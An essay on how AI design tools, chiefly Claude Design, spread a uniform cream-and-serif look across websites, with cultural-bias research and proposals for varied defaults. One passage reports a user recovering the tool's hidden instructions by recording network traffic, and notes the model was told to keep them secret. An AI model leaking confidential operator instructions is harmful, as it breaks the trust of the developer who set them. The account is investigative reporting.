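Some people used cream and rust before the look became associated with AI. Pixel Envy reacted to Chayka's list with mock dismay at recognising an off-white background and rusty orange accents. The designer Naz Hamid changed his personal site and, according to Simson's *The vibes are off*, wrote about avoiding terracotta and serifs so that nobody would think AI had generated the design. Another designer, Ethan Marcotte, cited Chayka's article when he explained his own redesign. Simson says he has become more deliberate in his design and writing so that his work looks made rather than generated.

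A style can become a sign of AI even when many people still use it. Suppose AI makes one new website in six, 40% of AI-made sites are cream, and 5% of human-made sites are cream. AI then accounts for about 62% of cream sites:

(1/6 × 0.40) / (1/6 × 0.40 + 5/6 × 0.05) ≈ 0.62

Anyone who assumes that a cream site is AI-made will be wrong more than a third of the time. If human designers respond by using the style less, so that only 2% of their sites are cream, AI's share of cream sites rises to 80%. Each designer who stops using cream makes it a more reliable sign of AI, which gives the remaining designers more reason to stop.

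This doesn't have to make the web less varied. Hamid took his new colours from blueprints, indigo dyes and denim, which had personal meaning for him, and other designers may make quite different choices. Indigo had itself been a sign of AI-made pages a year earlier. A business has more to lose by leaving a style. A roaster that has sold coffee in cream bags for ten years would lose some of its brand distinctiveness by changing them, and its customers may not associate cream with AI, unlike the professionals who redesigned their sites, who follow this subject closely.

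Some users stay close to the tool's default look. The blogger Joost asked Claude Design for ideas for a new site and liked its suggestion of a journal-style layout with serif headings. After going through many palettes, he himself chose parchment, dusk blue and terracotta. That palette is close to the default, though he may simply like those colours.

### How a developer shapes style

A developer's influence begins with the choice of training data, which can affect particular pictures as well as general habits. In *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, Valiukas recorded the data that passed between his browser and Claude Design while it built a website for an invented surf-retreat company. The site used 17 stock photographs from Unsplash, and 16 of their addresses worked, but the recording contained no search for images. Valiukas thinks the model had memorised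 the addresses of popular photographs. If he is right, several surf schools could receive the same well-known picture of a wave. He recorded only one session, so the tool may find images differently at other times.

Human raters' shared tastes can then reinforce a style. If a developer hired a few dozen designers to judge web pages, fashions within that group could spread to millions of pages.

Instructions are the part of a product that a developer can change most quickly. Valiukas found that Claude Design sent the model the same 30,240 characters of instructions with every request. The model was told to ask the user at least ten questions, offer three or more increasingly bold variations, and avoid gradient backgrounds and a list of overused typefaces. If nothing else suggested a style, it was to use Helvetica and slightly tinted whites. Claude Design ran on Opus 4.7, the same model that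 Anthropic sold separately, so Anthropic could change the look of the product's pages by editing the text of the instructions. Users wouldn't normally know about the instructions, because the model was also told not to reveal them.

These instructions had only a limited effect on the Salt & Suit page. Valiukas had supplied about 350 words on the business and nothing about colours or typefaces. The tool avoided every banned typeface, but the page still had serif headlines and a palette of bone, ink and terracotta. Anthropic considers the style suitable for hospitality businesses, which include surf retreats, and Valiukas's answers to the tool's questions may have influenced the result. Still, the case suggests that banning typefaces can change the details of a house style without changing the overall impression. Fraunces, one of the banned typefaces, was among the defaults of the later Opus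 4.8.

Templates give a developer more direct control. Claude Design came with ready-made parts, including phone-shaped frames, a shell for slide presentations and an animation system. These parts can be useful without being distinctive, but anything visible in them will recur in unrelated clients' work.

The product's reach adds to the effect of these choices. According to Anthropic's *Claude Design*, the tool is included in every Claude plan, even the free one, and is on by default for most organisations. Users can also send their designs to Adobe, Canva, Gamma, Lovable, Miro, Replit, Vercel and Wix. A page a firm publishes through Wix may therefore have Claude's design defaults, which a comparison of website builders by name would miss.

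Finally, the developer can compare the pages its model makes for all its clients to see how many roasters have a cream page. Anthropic must have examined a fair number of designs to describe Opus 4.8's habits in such detail. Outside researchers can send a model many test requests, as Parikh did with one-word questions, but they can't see which answers real customers keep and publish. Developers don't see everything either, since users edit pages after exporting them and some organisations don't let developers store their data.

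### Whose preferences a default carries

A default can also favour one country's conventions over another's. In the best-known experiment, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025), 118 people from India and the United States wrote about culturally familiar subjects with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. They also moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles, changing both what they wrote about and how they wrote.

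An AI assistant's suggestions can change Indian writing more than American writing even if both groups use them equally. For example, a scale might put a typical Indian style at 0, a typical American style at 10 and the suggestions at 9. If everyone takes a quarter of their text from the suggestions, the Indian average rises to 2.25 and the American average falls to 9.75. The gap shrinks from 10 to 7.5, and the Indian writers account for nine-tenths of the change, so an American who tested the assistant would hardly notice any effect.

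Because the study includes a comparison with unassisted writing, it is much stronger evidence than a collection of examples. But the participants were writing short texts for an experiment, not selling anything. An Indian firm with American customers might want copy in an American style, while one with local customers could end up sounding foreign to them. The study doesn't show how often either happens.

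The evidence on visual design is weaker. Shin and colleagues describe the Japanese retail chain for which models made minimalist pages and labelled the style a local preference, although Japanese web design often favours dense pages. They expect users with little design experience to accept such a page because it looks authoritative and because arguing with the model takes effort.

This is only one example, and a sparse page could suit some Japanese retailers, such as Muji, which is famous for plain design. The explanation is more worrying than the layout, because a foreign client could take it as evidence that the page follows local taste. To test whether models favour Western layouts, researchers could request pages for the same kinds of shop in many countries, in the local languages, and compare them with existing local sites. Shin and colleagues cite a study of website aesthetics in 44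 countries that could help provide the baseline.

Cream websites with italic serifs are a Western default, but they reflect the taste of boutique hotels, independent magazines and design studios rather than Western taste in general. Most American businesses don't have websites like this, so a plumber in Ohio may be about as far from the style as a plumber in Osaka.

### The case for cultural power

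Some people conclude from this that model developers have gained power over culture. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models are less like intelligent agents than like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that many others have produced. Every such technology has to simplify that information. A market, for example, reduces a great deal of knowledge to a price. On this view, a generated web page is a summary of many earlier pages, and the model's developer influences which of their features it keeps.

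Model developers' influence matters partly because of its scale. A design studio with a strong house style might serve a few dozen clients a year, whereas Lovable's users alone build or update far more projects than that every day. A few companies supply most of the leading models, and many website tools run on those models. The influence is also hard to see. Shin and colleagues contrast AI tools with Bootstrap and Tailwind, which a team adopts knowingly. Someone who types a description into a generator may believe any design is possible, and so may not realise there was a default to reject.

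The economics of web design could add to model developers' influence. In January 2026, Wathan said that Tailwind was more popular than ever, but that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80% (quoted in Willison, 2026). The documentation is how people find out about the paid products that fund the library. A likely cause is that coding assistants write Tailwind code for users who never open its website, though the figures alone can't establish that. If the people who make libraries, typefaces and templates can no longer earn a living from them, model developers will have fewer new styles to learn from.

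### The case against it

Companies have spread their own styles through software for decades. *which design era*, Tunguz's short history of interface design, describes how Google's Material Design gave Android and the web blocky shapes and bright colours, while Apple's use of Helvetica Neue influenced start-ups' presentations to investors. Times New Roman, which The Times of London commissioned in the 1930s, also spread widely and became close to a universal standard for documents. The US State Department recently returned to it after Secretary of State Marco Rubio criticised Calibri as too informal, which shows that an institution can reject a default when someone in charge cares about it.

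Template sellers had a comparable effect on small businesses. Two firms that bought the same template could end up with almost identical pages, whereas generated pages vary somewhat. However, template buyers usually choose from a gallery that shows the alternatives and sometimes how popular each one is. A generator that returns a single page doesn't show its users other options or their popularity.

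Users can override a generator's defaults, and this is getting easier for larger firms. Claude Design lets a company import its own components, fonts and colours, checks new pages against them, and allows an administrator to lock a team to one approved design system. A small roastery may not have a design system. Developers' defaults therefore have the most influence on firms with the least design material of their own, often those that couldn't previously afford a designer.

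Design styles also go out of date. Donska (2026), in *AI Makes Bad Design Look Good Enough*, compares today's AI designs to skeuomorphism, the earlier fashion for giving software realistic textures such as linen. That fashion once seemed obviously correct and later embarrassing. Nielsen, in *The AI Aesthetic*, argues more carefully that some conventions disappear with the fashion while others last. The three-line menu icon, for example, spread because phone screens were small, and it is still useful. By that reasoning, cream backgrounds, which don't solve any practical problem, are more likely to disappear than the layouts underneath them.

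AI also produces more than one look. Commonweal complains about AI-made flyers with six typefaces, brushstrokes, flames and confetti. These are very different from a restrained cream page, but they also quickly came to seem alike. A shop that used both kinds of tool might publish a calm website and a frantic poster, each similar to those of neighbouring shops.

If many brands accept the same look, brands that look different may gain. Richardson argues in *What new AI design tools mean for brand typography* (2026) that Claude Design makes brands seem safe and generic, so distinctive ones can stand out more. A custom look pays only if customers notice the difference and it brings in more than it costs.

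Cheap tools also let more people publish. Someone with an unusual product and no money for a designer can now have a decent website, and the product adds variety to the market even if the website's design is ordinary. Counting only the variety of page designs would miss that gain. But greater access doesn't resolve the complaint about sameness, because the new businesses could all use the same cream background.

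The change from purple to cream suggests that model developers have a great deal of influence over commercial design but only partial control over it. Wathan's apology and Chayka's article were about ten months apart, so if the new look spread as widely as observers believe, developers can change the appearance of many unrelated businesses in less than a year. Yet Anthropic doesn't seem to have intended either look. It told its customers how to avoid purple, then had to tell them how to avoid cream, so it apparently can't easily get rid of its own model's default styles.

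Researchers could measure the size of that influence by recording each month what share of newly registered business websites combine a warm off-white background with serif headings. If the share rose soon after a new model came out, and only among sites made with tools that use the model, the model would be a likely cause. If it rose just as much among sites built by hand, a general fashion would be the better explanation, although designers can also copy AI-made pages.

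### What developers could do differently

Shin and colleagues propose style adapters that communities would manage, and a hidden label on each finished page recording which style its maker chose. Developers collecting training data could then distinguish deliberate designs from generic output and give the deliberate ones more weight. The researchers worry that generic pages will otherwise fill the web and future models will learn from them. Labels would help only if most tools added them honestly. Even then, someone who clicked the first option would get the same label as someone who knew the tradition well.

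Regional defaults would be simpler. A tool could detect a request in Japanese and start with a denser page. That might suit the average Japanese customer better, but this approach could also turn national averages into stereotypes, for example by giving every Korean restaurant ink paintings. Regional defaults could make design more varied worldwide, but they wouldn't do much to distinguish brands within a local market. A roaster in Osaka competes with other roasters in Osaka, and they would all get the same starting point.

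Anthropic's recommendation to propose several directions leaves more of the decision to the user. A developer could go further and vary the default, for example by starting each new client with a different palette and layout. In the earlier example of five palettes, choosing them equally often would cut the chance that two clients get the same one from 43% to 20%. The developer would have to exclude unsuitable combinations from the random choice, such as a confetti design for a funeral director. Nothing in Google Labs' live test suggests that users would mind.

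Developers could also publish how varied their models' designs are. They could give each new model the same set of briefs, such as briefs for fifty coffee roasters and fifty dentists, and report the share of pages that use the most common palette, the effective number of layouts and the average similarity of each page to its closest match. Fixed briefs wouldn't reveal any customer's work. The outside benchmark of fifteen models already does something similar for software screens, but only a developer can check whether results on test briefs match what its customers publish.

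Such figures would need a human baseline and a quality score. They would also have to compare businesses in the same trade, because a model could make dentists' pages look very different from coffee roasters' pages and still give every roaster the same cream-colored page.
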